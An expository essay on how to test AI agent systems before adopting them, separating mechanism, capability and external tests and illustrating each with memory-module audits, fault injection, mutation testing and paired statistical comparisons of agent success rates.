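# Mechanism, capability and external tests in the acceptance of AI systems

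## Three questions an acceptance test has to answer

Acceptance is the decision to adopt, release or merge a system, or a change to one, based on stated evidence. A hospital makes such a decision when it buys a diagnostic tool, as does a programmer who approves a colleague's edit to a shared code base. For AI, the decision usually concerns an AI system, meaning a model and the software around it, such as prompts, tools, memory and checks. Evaluators test the system and report the results, often reduced to one number, such as the share of benchmark tasks the system completed.

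A single score is a poor basis for deciding whether to accept a system. It does not show whether the system would have scored the same without the part that the developers just added, or whether the score would hold on different tasks. Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a chapter on experiments in education, held that scientific evidence requires at least one comparison, and that researchers should take equal care over both sides of it. A score reported alone provides no comparison, and it can also be unclear what the score measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured the ability it was meant to measure. Some of the other benchmarks may be good,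 but their articles do not give readers that evidence. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A memory module for a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that changes software with little help. It reads a bug report, searches the repository (the project's files and their history), edits the code and runs the project's tests. Suppose one such agent keeps no information from earlier tasks. Its developers write a memory module that saves a short note after each task and, when a new task begins, finds the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. They now want to merge the module into the product.

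The module might save its notes and then fail to retrieve them. It might retrieve the right note without improving the agent's performance, because the agent would have found the bug anyway or because it ignores the note. Or the agent might improve only on the developers' own repositories, whose conventions shaped how the module writes notes.

The baseline here is the same agent without the module, though an agent with a plain text file of notes would be harder to beat. An ablation removes or disables one part while everything else stays fixed. For example, the evaluators could switch off the lookup but let the module keep saving notes. The oracle is the rule or program that determines whether the agent passed, and for bug fixes it is usually a set of executable tests. An author-designed fixture is a fixed test case, with its expected result, from the people or the AI that built the system.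 For the module, it might be a saved note about time zones, a query about a date bug, and the expectation that the query retrieves the note.

A held-out test is one that neither the developers nor the system sees until development has ended. This is hard to ensure for language models, because the test may already be in their training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) looks for signs of this in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks whose issues, code and tests come from public repositories. Human experts split each problem statement into pieces and revealed them to the model one round at a time, from broad to specific. After each round they checked whether the model had produced something that the prompt did not yet contain, such as the name of the affected file, the logic of the repair or the patch itself. If the memory module's developers use such tasks as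 their held-out test, the model may have seen them in training even if the developers have not looked at them.

### What each test claims and what it leaves open

The developers' case for merging rests on three claims, each with its own test:

1. **Mechanism:** the module runs during tasks, saves and retrieves notes as described, and affects what the agent does. A mechanism test checks this for any internal part.
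2. **Capability:** the agent with the module performs its tasks better than a stated baseline. A capability test makes that comparison.
3. **External performance:** the finished system performs well on cases that its developers neither wrote nor tuned on, including cases written to make it fail. An external test supplies those cases.

Passing a mechanism test does not show that the mechanism is useful. *REM* (2026), a study of experience memory for coding agents, used a benchmark with 99 bug-fixing tasks, a pool of 300 solved trajectories (records of an agent's earlier work) and a label marking which trajectory is related to each task. The label lets evaluators score retrieval separately from its effect on the repair. *REM* treats the share of resolved tasks as the primary result and the match with the label as secondary, because other trajectories may also be useful, which makes the label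 only an approximate measure of whether the agent retrieved the right one.

There is some direct evidence that an agent can retrieve a memory without it helping. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a paired test in which reminders of its last finding made no measurable difference to a small coding agent built on the Gemma 4 model. The test covered one agent and one simple kind of reminder, so it shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often. Older memory benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. According to *VibeMemBench* (2026), benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval use question answering to test memory over long conversations, and do not measure whether useful memories change the success of executable code.

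*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. It maps 262 papers on the validation of agentic systems, which act over many steps, and describes a "decomposition mismatch": classical testing builds claims about a system from evidence about its components and a bounded set of their interactions, but agents often fail because of how the planner, memory, tools and users interact. The mismatch is the paper's own conceptual contrast and is not based on a count of failures. It fits the memory module well enough, since a correct note can still send the agent to the wrong file if it arrives at the wrong moment.

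Passing a capability test does not show why the agent improved or where else it would improve. An average gain can also hide regressions. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) freezes the memory, starts each task from a fixed repository state and counts both the tasks that memory improves and the regressions it causes. If a memory module lets the agent solve twelve more tasks out of a hundred but makes it fail nine that it would otherwise have solved, the net gain is three, and a team whose work resembles those nine should not merge the module. *REM* counts a run that ends without a usable patch as unresolved, so a module that makes the agent run out of time cannot score higher by having those runs excluded.

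Success on an external test does not show that the module caused it. An agent built on a strong model may do well on unfamiliar repositories even with the memory switched off, and only a comparison with the baseline would reveal this. The external result also applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. Even so, the test covers something that the developers' fixtures cannot, because people who test their own work tend to build the same assumptions into the work and the tests. A team that accepts a change only if it passes all of these tests is applying a conjunctive criterion.

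### Older distinctions that nearly fit

Engineers have long separated verification from validation. The usual source for the distinction is Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reproduces it as two questions. Verification is "am I building the product right?" and validation is "am I building the right product?" UC Irvine's course slides, *Lifecycle Verification & Validation*, explain verification as comparison with the specification and validation as a check against users' needs.

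A mechanism test is mostly verification, while capability and external tests are closer to validation. The boundary depends on the specification. If the developers write "resolves 5% more issues than the baseline" into the requirements, the capability test becomes verification. A module could pass all three tests and still be the wrong product, for instance because its users do not want an agent that keeps notes on their code.

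Psychologists faced a different difficulty because they wanted to measure things that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. Its example is a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs support from other studies, because the test might measure something else, such as academic ambition. Construct validity is the soundness of this inference from score to attribute. The claim that an agent learns from experience requires construct validity, whereas the claim that the agent fixes more of these bugs does not.

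Evaluators also often borrow Campbell and Stanley's distinction between internal and external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the experiment itself. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measures the effect generalises to. Campbell and Stanley called internal validity the basic minimum for interpreting any experiment, and thought the question of external validity could never be answered completely.

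For the memory module, internal validity concerns whether adding the module caused the rise in solved tasks. Evaluators can establish this in a capability test without looking inside the module, so it is a mistake to pair the mechanism test with internal validity in the way one might pair the external test with external validity. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) distinguishes causal description, which states what follows when someone deliberately changes something, from causal explanation, which states through which parts and processes it follows. Someone can know that flicking a switch lights the room without being able to explain the circuit. The mechanism test is meant to provide a causal explanation. It also needs internal validity of its own whenever it includes an ablation, because an ablation is itself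 an experiment.

Someone can have either kind of knowledge without the other. Shadish and colleagues describe the cancer drug Endostatin, which Judah Folkman's team in Boston reported to shrink tumours by limiting their blood supply. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with drug shipped from Folkman's laboratory, until they went there and learned how to handle and inject it. They knew the mechanism, but the effect also depended on details that the explanation left out.

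Knowing the mechanism can be useful even when the agent fixes more bugs. Shadish and colleagues accept that practical solutions do not always need an explanation, and that policymakers rely on many dependable effects that nobody fully understands. But they argue that an explanation helps with repair when something stops working, and identifies the features that must be present for an effect to carry over to a new place. If the module helps because its notes record the quirks of one project's build scripts, its developers can predict trouble on other projects before any external test, though they would still have to run the test.

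Another reason to keep the questions apart is that researchers can identify a cause correctly and still misname it for years. Shadish and colleagues made this point in reply to Cronbach and other critics, who proposed folding internal validity into construct validity. Cronbach had objected that internal validity is trivial because it supports only a local statement about the past. In the Hawthorne studies of factory work, researchers first attributed effects to lighting and later to obtrusive observers. Likewise, a capability test could correctly show that the memory module helps, even though something other than memory is responsible. For example, the module might lengthen the prompt, which makes the agent read the bug report twice.

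"External test" and "external validity" correspond more closely, but not exactly. Whether a test is external, as defined above, depends on who wrote the cases and who tuned on them, whereas external validity depends on how much the cases differ from one another and from the original ones. For example, a test written by outsiders can still cover only one narrow kind of repository.

Authors use different names for the three questions, and no standard fixes them. *REM* contrasts retrieval quality with the effect of the retrieved trajectory, *VibeMemBench* refers to a matched memory-on versus memory-off effect, and Mirto and colleagues contrast components with trajectories. The split into mechanism, capability and external tests is a way to organise such evidence. The same word can also have different meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026),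 which covers trials with human participants, notes that "uplift" can mean a gain in human performance in one organisation's documents and a change between model versions in another's. It also warns that a well-run trial with a badly chosen outcome gives "a credible answer to the wrong question", because strength in one kind of validity does not make up for a gap in another.

### Validity depends on the claim

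Much of the confusion over names disappears once evaluators write down what they intend to claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) builds a framework on this idea, separating the measurement (15 of 20 olympiad problems solved) from the evaluation that interprets it and the claim someone then makes. The same olympiad score is reasonable evidence that a system can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but very little evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. On this view, validity is a property of the link between evidence and claim, so a test can be valid for one use and invalid for another.

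The procedure begins with the object of the claim. It may be a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot. They then check whether they measured that same object or a different one, and whether the step from one to the other passes through a construct in between. The wider the gap, the more evidence the claim needs:

| Claim about the memory module | Gap between test and claim | What the evaluators must chiefly show |
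|---|---|---|
| The agent fixes more bugs of the kind tested | Small: they measured the thing itself | The tasks cover the relevant kinds of bug, and the result holds in the settings where the claim should apply |
| The agent will save maintainers time | Wider: a different measurable outcome | Fixed bugs predict time saved |
| The agent learns from experience | Widest: a construct | The score reflects learning, and does not merely reflect longer prompts or memorised patches |

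The requirements in the first row, which Salaudeen and colleagues call content and external validity, apply to the other rows too. Their framework also includes consequential validity, which concerns the real effects of using a test and acting on its result. None of the framework's five main forms of validity concerns whether an internal part of the system runs as described, so the mechanism claim needs separate treatment. The framework is also hard to apply in practice to claims about constructs, because these need an agreed map of how abstract abilities relate to each other and to observable scores, which Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge is still missing for AI.

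Validity has no fixed pass mark, so stakeholders should state beforehand how much risk they will tolerate. They should identify where the evidence is weak, require more of it where errors would do more harm, review the case together and publish the decision with their reasons. The same claim and evidence can then justify "go" in one setting and "no-go" in another. A hobby project could reasonably merge the memory module after a modest gain on a few dozen bugs, while a bank would want independent replication before the agent worked on its payment code.

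## Testing whether the internal parts work

A mechanism test has to show that a part runs and that it affects what the agent does. A coverage report is not enough because it only lists the lines of code that ran during a test, and code can run on every task and change nothing. Evaluators have to trace the part's result from where the code computes it to where the agent acts on it.

### Six steps for the memory module

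For the coding agent's memory module, a mechanism test could go like this:

1. **Write down the claim.** The evaluators state what the module computes, from which inputs, and what the agent should do differently when the result changes. "Remembers past work" is too vague to fail. "Finds the three saved notes closest in meaning to the bug report and adds them to the prompt" is specific enough.
2. **Check that the product calls the module.** A search of the code finds the callers. The evaluators then confirm that those callers run in the product itself, because sometimes only the tests use them.
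3. **Follow the value to an output.** The notes must end up in the prompt or in some decision the agent makes. A line in a log file does not count unless something reads it.
4. **Change the value.** The evaluators replace the retrieved note with a different one, keep everything else fixed, and compare what the agent does. Agents vary from run to run, so each version needs several runs.
5. **Inject a fault.** They corrupt the saved notes, or make the lookup return an outdated one, and see whether the code that should catch the problem does so.
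6. **Repair or replace the part.** If the module failed an earlier step, they repair it or swap in a version that works, and test again. This is a positive control, a case in which a sound test should report an effect. Without one, a test that finds no effect might simply be unable to find any.

### An audit of 25 modules

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, applied most of these steps to an open-source agent system, which they do not name. Its documentation lists 25 modules with names from cognitive science, such as theory of mind, causal reasoning and global workspace (a theory of consciousness in which mental contents compete and the winner becomes available to the whole mind). They asked four questions about each module:

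- What is its core computation?
- Is it a real algorithm, a table of rules, a simple heuristic under a grander name, a stub, or a name whose definition the code does not implement?
- Does its value reach any output?
- What side effects does it have?

They applied the third question strictly. A value counted as arriving only if it affected what the system did next or the content it returned, so a decorative phrase before the reply did not count.

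In 18 of the 25 modules, the computed value never reached any production output. The other seven got partial marks. Four reached the output only as decorative text or unused metadata, two had results that the system discarded or replaced with a made-up success, and one ended in a real call to the language model but did not use seven results it had already computed. None of the 25 influenced the system's choice of what to do next, and the self-awareness module's uncertainty estimate was chosen at random.

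Chen and colleagues also describe three forms of idle wiring, in which code looks connected but contributes nothing:

- **Connected but never called.** The thalamic filter, which should route signals, holds connections to four other modules and calls none of them.
- **Called but inert.** The module that coordinates two "hemispheres" has an empty broadcast function, and five different input values produced the same balance of 0.5.
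- **Called but blind to content.** The global workspace calculates a consciousness score without reading what the other modules contain. Two hundred different contents produced the same score, 0.3867.

Searching the code for callers would reveal the filter's unused connections, but not the faults in the hemisphere module or the workspace, because that code does run. A tester can expose both of those faults by changing the input and finding that the output stays identical.

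These verdicts came from reading code. To test them, Chen and colleagues wrote down numerical predictions for 11 modules, froze them before collecting any data, and then ran the experiments. A twelfth experiment covered a module from another system. Of the 61 frozen criteria, the results confirmed 53, partly confirmed two and falsified five. One remained ambiguous because of its wording. Most of the confirmed criteria predicted that a module would fail, so the 53 confirmations don't mean that the modules worked. They also don't show much forecasting skill, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the failures were already visible in the code. The experiments added measurements to what the code showed. For example, the causal reasoning module got the direction of cause right in exactly half of the balanced test cases, which is no better than chance.

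The holographic memory module affected the rest of the system by accident. It resets the random number generator that the whole program shares, which shifted another component's output from 0.3238 to 0.5356, although the module's own result never reached an output. An evaluator who switched the module off might have seen behaviour change and concluded that the memory worked. Step 4 therefore changes the value and leaves the rest of the module running.

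The experiments fell into five kinds of failure, which differ in how easily a developer could repair them:

| What went wrong | Example | Prospect of repair |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the surrounding code cuts off a real algorithm | Planner, state controller | Good: both repairs worked |
| The algorithm itself is broken | Reward learner | Moderate: the repair exposed a second fault |
| The code lacks the operation that defines the concept | Causal reasoning | None without new code |
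| The module corrupts unrelated state | Holographic memory | Predicted to be easy to contain |
| The computation never runs on real inputs | Global workspace, thalamic filter | Mixed, also a prediction |

The two successful repairs served as positive controls. The planner could not solve the example in its own documentation. It started from a complexity of 12 with a target of 5 and stalled at 7. Chen and colleagues found five faults in the code around its search. Repairing four of them raised the success rate on a suite of 36 tasks from 0.028 (one task) to 0.639, and repairing the fifth raised it to 1.000. Their prediction that the first four repairs would be enough is one of the five falsified criteria.

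The state controller computed an adjustment to its output and then discarded it. When Chen and colleagues connected the adjustment by multiplication, test error fell by 52%, from 2.61 to 1.26. Connecting it by addition slightly increased the error. They had expected neither connection to help, so the improvement from multiplication falsified another criterion and counted in the module's favour.

These repairs show that the audit could distinguish a disconnected mechanism from a useless one, but they are weak evidence that either the planner or the controller is useful. Chen and colleagues wrote the planner's tasks themselves, chose a task for the controller that suited its mathematics, and reported only one training run for the controller.

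The other system, Aura, calculates a measure of how strongly a system's parts are integrated and checks the result against shuffled data. The check worked when Chen and colleagues ran it alone, giving 0.000 for random noise and 0.84 to 0.91 for strongly coupled signals. But the live code looked up its data in a table that covered only two of four subsystems. The subsystem selected in their tests was missing from the table, so the code skipped the check without reporting an error and labelled noise as integrated. Two of the five falsified criteria come from this failure.

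The audit has serious limits. It covers one main system and a single module of another. AI agents with read-only access produced the 25 verdicts, and nobody measured whether two such agents would agree about the same module, though the agents recorded line numbers so that others could check their work. Experiments on 11 of the 25 modules contradicted none of the verdicts, but the other 14 verdicts rest on reading code alone. The audit would also have missed any caller outside the repository. It provides good evidence that a system can have many modules that do nothing, but little evidence of how often this happens.

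### A census of 59 systems

*The Testability Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider group of projects, 59 of the most popular Python repositories on GitHub that declare a cognitive architecture. Without running any code, the study checked whether the code files named in each project's main documentation exist. The existence of these files is roughly what an evaluator needs before starting a mechanism test.

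Thirteen repositories (22%) had no references to code files, so there was nothing to check. In 21 (36%), every referenced file existed. The other 25 (42%) had at least one dangling reference, meaning a reference to a missing file. Among those 25, the median share of missing files was 8% and the highest was 79.5%.

To check whether the documentation had gone out of date, the group searched the projects' histories for all 186 missing files and found that 159 (85.5%) had never existed in any visible version. One repository accounts for 66 of these, so the percentage does not describe a typical project. Still, in 18 of the 25 repositories, none of the missing files had ever existed.

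Three of the group's four preregistered hypotheses failed or lacked support. The group predicted that the gap would be nearly universal, but only 42% of projects had one, below the preregistered threshold of 50%. That figure counts 13 repositories with nothing to check as having no missing files. Excluding them raises the share to 54%, which would have passed. Projects that used more cognitive vocabulary did not have more dangling references. Five older cognitive architectures had no dangling references, but they did not differ significantly from the other projects (p = 0.059).

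Only one of the 59 projects, Aura, came with executable criteria that could prove its claims wrong. The census cannot show whether existing code computes what its name suggests, so it does not indicate how often audits of other projects would find a result like 18 dead modules out of 25.

### Mechanisms that run without effect

SuperLocalMemory, a memory system for AI agents, is closer to the coding agent's module. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, its developers (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) list ten mechanisms they had built and connected that either had no effect or failed in ways they could not see from the available signals. Two of the ten were errors in their previous paper: a misleading cost figure and a benchmark command that ran a very old release.

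One of the ten is a component that should learn which retrieval settings work best. It describes each setting with two numbers, α and β, and estimates the setting's success rate as α / (α + β). After each use it receives a reward r between 0 and 1 and updates the numbers:

α ← α + r  
β ← β + (1 − r)

Bhardwaj and colleagues examined three data stores with 459 settings and 5,657 recorded uses. The rewards for every setting averaged exactly 0.5, so every estimate was still at its starting value. The component had learned no preferences, but its usage counter kept rising as it would if the component were working.

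Neutral rewards also do harm, because they reduce the effect of later, real evidence. With α and β both at 1, a single success raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.667. After 200 neutral rewards, the same success raises it by only 0.0025, because the neutral rewards have steadily increased the component's confidence that every setting is average.

The developers traced one cause to two pieces of code that were each correct. One gave a placeholder name to any session that lacked a real one, and the other refused to match feedback to placeholder names, so no feedback could reach the learner. Bhardwaj and colleagues then compared three conditions, each with 120 recalls. No estimate moved with the fault present, but all 82 settings in use moved once it was removed. In the third condition, a negative control, the fault was absent but the simulated agent did not act on what it had retrieved, and again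 no estimate moved. So the repaired component responds to feedback and does not learn merely because the system has filed a record. In the developers' live store, however, all 165 estimates were still at 0.5.

Another of the ten should have made the system forget information from less trusted sources faster. It sets the forgetting rate to

λ × (1 + κ × (1 − τ)),

where λ is the ordinary rate, τ is trust in the source and κ controls how much trust matters. Before looking up the trust value, the code checks whether a certain table has an author column. That table has none, so the code always assumes full trust (τ = 1), and the formula reduces to λ. The author data was in a neighbouring table, on 4,340 rows.

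SuperLocalMemory also passed 2,199 of 2,200 repetitions of eleven reliability scenarios, many with injected faults, while all ten failures were present. The developers had designed the scenarios around failures they expected. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that whether a mechanism is implemented, reachable and effective are three separate questions. A text search can show that the code exists, and tracing the calls can show that the system reaches it, but showing that it has an effect requires a check that does not rely on the mechanism's own output. One of their monitors reported good health for over an hour while a form of retrieval was off, because it inferred health from the output it controlled.

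The replacement check for learners compares each estimate with its starting value. It can raise a false alarm when real successes and failures balance exactly, because the estimate then equals its starting value, just as it would with no feedback. The ten cases come from one codebase on two machines, and the developers found them during ordinary use. Nobody knows how many other mechanisms the developers would need to examine to say how common such failures are.

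### Making sure the fault arrives

Fault injection, step 5, usually happens at the boundary between the agent and something it uses. *AgentCheck* (2026) tests an agent by changing a tool's response before the agent receives it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that also injects faults into model calls, safety checks and messages between agents. The injector records each fault that fires in a separate log, which the fault detector under test cannot access.

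The record matters because a planned fault does not always occur. If the evaluators attach a fault to the agent's second database query and the agent makes only one, the run will look fine. Without the record, they might count it as evidence that the agent handled the fault.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) requires that the fault takes effect and that the agent receives the false information. Both happened in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. The larger problem was that the agent often did not see the evidence against the fault in time.

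In one test, a customer asks an agent to change an airline booking. An injected fault blocks the change, but the tool still reports success. The agent could discover this by reading the booking again. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report. It never saw the unchanged booking in 57 of those runs, saw it only after first using the false report in 27, and had already seen it in 17. Only those 17 runs support the claim that the agent ignored evidence it already had. The rates also differed sharply between models. One saw the booking in time in all 29 of its runs, while another never saw it in 30 runs.

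The flight-date test by He and colleagues gives much stronger evidence of failure. The fault moved a trip's return date earlier, but the same response still contained the outbound flight, which contradicted the new date. The agents used the false date in all 149 runs. The two results suggest repairing different parts of an agent. An agent that never rereads the booking needs a step that makes it do so, whereas an agent that already has the contradictory information needs a better way to detect the contradiction.

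### Testing the tests

A passing test is weak evidence that code works if the test would also pass on broken code. Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A program makes many copies of the code under test, each with one small fault, such as "greater than" in place of "at least". Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the tests kill it if they pass on the original code and fail on the copy. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the total.

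*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied mutation testing to ten widely used open-source agents. It concentrated on code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool request and decides whether to run it. On average, the projects' own tests ran 44.27% of the lines in this code and killed 33.60% of the mutants. The scores ranged from 3.58% for RD-Agent, a research agent, to 70.94% for Kimi Code, a coding agent. About 38% of mutants survived because no test ran the faulty code. Another 26% survived even though tests ran the faulty code, and a coverage report would not have revealed these missed faults.

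Xiong and colleagues sampled 700 decision points and checked whether the tests covered every outcome. The tests covered every outcome for 38% of the decisions about tool actions but only 18% of those about recovering from errors, the code that an injected fault should trigger.

Mutants are artificial, so a low score does not prove that the software has real faults. Xiong and colleagues therefore built a tool that writes new tests for the neglected code. It found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time of writing.

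Some tests run the right code and still cannot fail, because of how they obtain the expected answer. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, studied this in an air traffic control simulator, which is ordinary software, not an AI agent. Across four modules and 366 mutants, Canedo's large set of automatically generated tests caught three mutants that the hand-written tests had missed.

The clearest example is a test of aircraft that circle while they wait to land. The test measured the width of the circuit and compared it with an expected width, allowing a difference of 6%. But it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function, using the aircraft's actual speed. When a mutant lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, the measured and expected widths both shrank by 24%. If a fault multiplies both the measurement m and the expected value e by k, their ratio doesn't change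 (km / ke = m / e), so the test still passes, however large the fault is and however many inputs are tested.

Canedo changed the test to take the speed from published flight procedures, without adding any checks, and it caught eight more of the 46 mutants in that module. In the opposite experiment, Canedo made a sound test of another module read its value from the running program, and the number of mutants it caught fell from 18 to 14 out of 19.

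The same three tests catch all eight extra mutants, so the eight amount to a single problem counted several times. Taking a value from the code under test is also often harmless. Canedo repaired six such cases, and two of them accounted for 11 of the 12 additional mutants caught. All the figures come from one system and one author, but the arithmetic applies to any software. If a test of the memory module calls the module's own similarity function to decide which note it should have retrieved, a fault in that function can change the expected note and the retrieved note in the same way, so the evaluators should write down the right note beforehand.

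### What a pass supports

If the memory module passes every step, the faults reach their targets, and the tests kill most of the mutants, the evaluators can conclude that the module works as described and changes the agent's behavior, at least in the version and conditions they tested. These results don't show that the agent behaves better. In Chen and colleagues' audit, a repair stabilized the reward learner's estimates, which had been growing without limit, but the learner still did worse than a textbook version of the same algorithm. Bhardwaj and colleagues showed that feedback now reaches their repaired component, but they report no experiment on whether its learning improves what the agent does.

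## Testing whether the system performs its tasks better

A capability test runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the new part and compares how many it completes. Everything else stays the same, including the model and its settings, the prompts, the tools, the starting state of each task, and the limits on time and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). If the new part is a memory module, notes the agent saves in one run may contain the answer when it reads them in the next run of the same task, so the evaluators should restore the memory to the same state before every run.

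### Counting gains and losses

Suppose the evaluators run both versions once on each of n tasks. Tasks that both versions solve, or that neither solves, add nothing to the difference. The result depends on b, the number of tasks that only the candidate solves, and c, the number that only the baseline solves. The gain in the success rate is

(b − c) / n

and its standard error, roughly how far the gain would vary between different samples of similar tasks, is

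√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The formula for the standard error comes from scoring each task +1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is (b − c)/n and the mean squared score is (b + c)/n. The variance of a single task's score is the mean squared score minus the square of the mean score. Dividing it by n and then taking the square root gives the standard error.

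The memory module that wins twelve tasks out of a hundred and loses nine has a gain of 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.6. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to +12, so the developers can't distinguish the gain from no effect. If the module kept winning and losing tasks at the same rates, the developers would need about 900 tasks before the interval excluded zero. Pairing still helps a lot, because the standard error would have been about 7 points if they had tested each version on a different set of a hundred tasks and each had solved about half.

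A module that wins three tasks and loses none also gains 3 points, with a standard error of 1.7. The formula understates the uncertainty here because so few tasks changed. If the module made no difference, each of the three changes would be equally likely to be a win or a loss, and all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. With counts this small, evaluators should calculate that probability directly.

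Developers sometimes want a part for a reason other than better performance, such as lower cost. They then check that any loss in performance stays within a non-inferiority margin they declared before testing.

### Policy checks for an airline agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran a paired comparison on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and a second model plays the customer. The agent must follow a written policy and change bookings with the tools provided. The benchmark then compares the final database with the correct one. The tools carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.

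Reddy and colleagues added four checks, short programs that inspect each proposed change before it happens. They block ineligible cancellations, improper baggage updates, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent has not read. When a check blocks a change, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The checks make no model calls.

The same code ran both versions on 50 tasks, five times each. Successful runs rose from 74 of 250 (29.6%) to 105 (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points.

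### Repeated runs of the same task

Running each task five times allows for variation in the agent's behaviour, but the 250 runs of 50 tasks are not independent, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together depending on its difficulty. Treating the baseline's runs as independent would give its success rate a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. A calculation from the published success figures that allows for the grouping by task gives about 4.6 points.

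Evaluators can handle this by first averaging each task's runs. They then take the difference between the two versions on each of the n tasks, and divide the standard deviation of these differences by √n to get the standard error of the average gain. Reddy and colleagues used a bootstrap, which serves the same purpose. They drew 50 tasks at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, kept all the runs of each task they drew, and recalculated the gain. They repeated this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the gains ran from 4.0 to 21.2 points.

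They then repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task, three times as many as before. The gain was 12.3 points, with an interval from 4.1 to 21.3. The interval was just as wide as before, which suggests that most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. The repetition makes it unlikely that lucky runs produced the gain, but it gives little evidence about other airline tasks.

An average success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Two other measures do:

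- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all k runs succeed.

If an agent succeeds in s of m runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − s, k) / C(m, k)  
pass^k = C(s, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. Evaluators then average over the tasks.

An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the others has the same average success rate, 50%, as an agent that solves every task half of the time. The first agent scores 50% on both pass@5 (at least one of five attempts succeeds) and pass^5 (all five succeed), while the second scores 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5. A programmer who can run an agent five times and reliably pick out a working patch would prefer the second agent. An airline whose customers each get one attempt has more reason to look at pass^5.

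The airline agent's pass^5 rose from 8.0% to 26.0% with the checks. The agent solved 13 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, up from 4 without the checks, so they did more than add occasional successes.

### Where the gain comes from

A part can only help on tasks where it does something. If it acts on a share f of tasks and raises the success rate on those tasks by d, it contributes f × d to the average gain. For example, if the mechanism test shows that the memory module retrieves a relevant note on 20% of tasks, and that such a note raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, the expected gain in the capability test is 2 points. A capability test on a hundred tasks would probably not detect a gain that small.

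Reddy and colleagues split their tasks by whether any check fired in the version that had them:

| Tasks | Share of tasks | Success without checks | Success with checks | Contribution to the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check fired | 26 of 50 | 13.8% | 33.1% | 10.0 points |
| No check fired | 24 of 50 | 46.7% | 51.7% | 2.4 points |
| All | 50 of 50 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 points |

In the first row, f is 0.52 and d is 19.2 points, which gives a product of 10.0. Of the 31 net extra successes, 25 came from tasks where a check fired. The other six came from tasks where no check fired, and the interval for that group, from −5.0 to +14.2 points, includes zero. We would expect this pattern if the checks caused the gain. If both groups had improved equally, something else would probably have caused it.

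The same relation explains why the choice of tasks matters. On eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues picked because this kind of failure was common in them, the gain was 30.0 points. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, a different check never fired in 200 entries, so f was zero and the check could have no effect. The success rate still fell from 52.5% to 51.0%, which gives an idea of how much results vary by chance.

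A stronger model, GPT-5.2, triggered the checks on only 18 of the 50 tasks, but its success on those tasks rose from 33.3% to 66.7%. Its overall gain was 10.4 points (interval 0.4 to 20.8). Nobody repeated that experiment, and Reddy and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

The group also examined the checks one by one. The cancellation check blocked 161 requests, all correctly according to the benchmark's reference solutions, while the baggage check blocked 42, only two of them correctly. In a set of five candidate checks, removing the cancellation check lowered success, while removing any of the others raised it slightly. The evidence therefore supports the cancellation check much more than the set as a whole.

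Part of the gain may have other explanations. The message that explains each rejection may help the agent even without the block, and the group did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. They also wrote the checks from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks throughout, holding none back.

### Tasks that cannot show a gain

A new part shows no gain if the agent already solves every task without it, or if the agent fails every task with and without it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, studied this problem for agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent consults when needed. They cite an evaluation of 49 public skills for software engineering, 39 of which produced no gain. For 24 of these, the agent passed every task with or without the skill. For the other 15,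 its pass rate was below 100% and the same with or without the skill. These two groups look identical in a report that gives only the gain, so evaluators should report the success rates with and without the skill.

A high score without the part is ambiguous too. The model may already have the capability that the part is supposed to supply, or the task may not need that capability at all. Wang and colleagues separate the two by bringing in other models. They admit a task only if at least one other model scores more than 0.1 higher with the skill than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

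max (A − U) > 0.1

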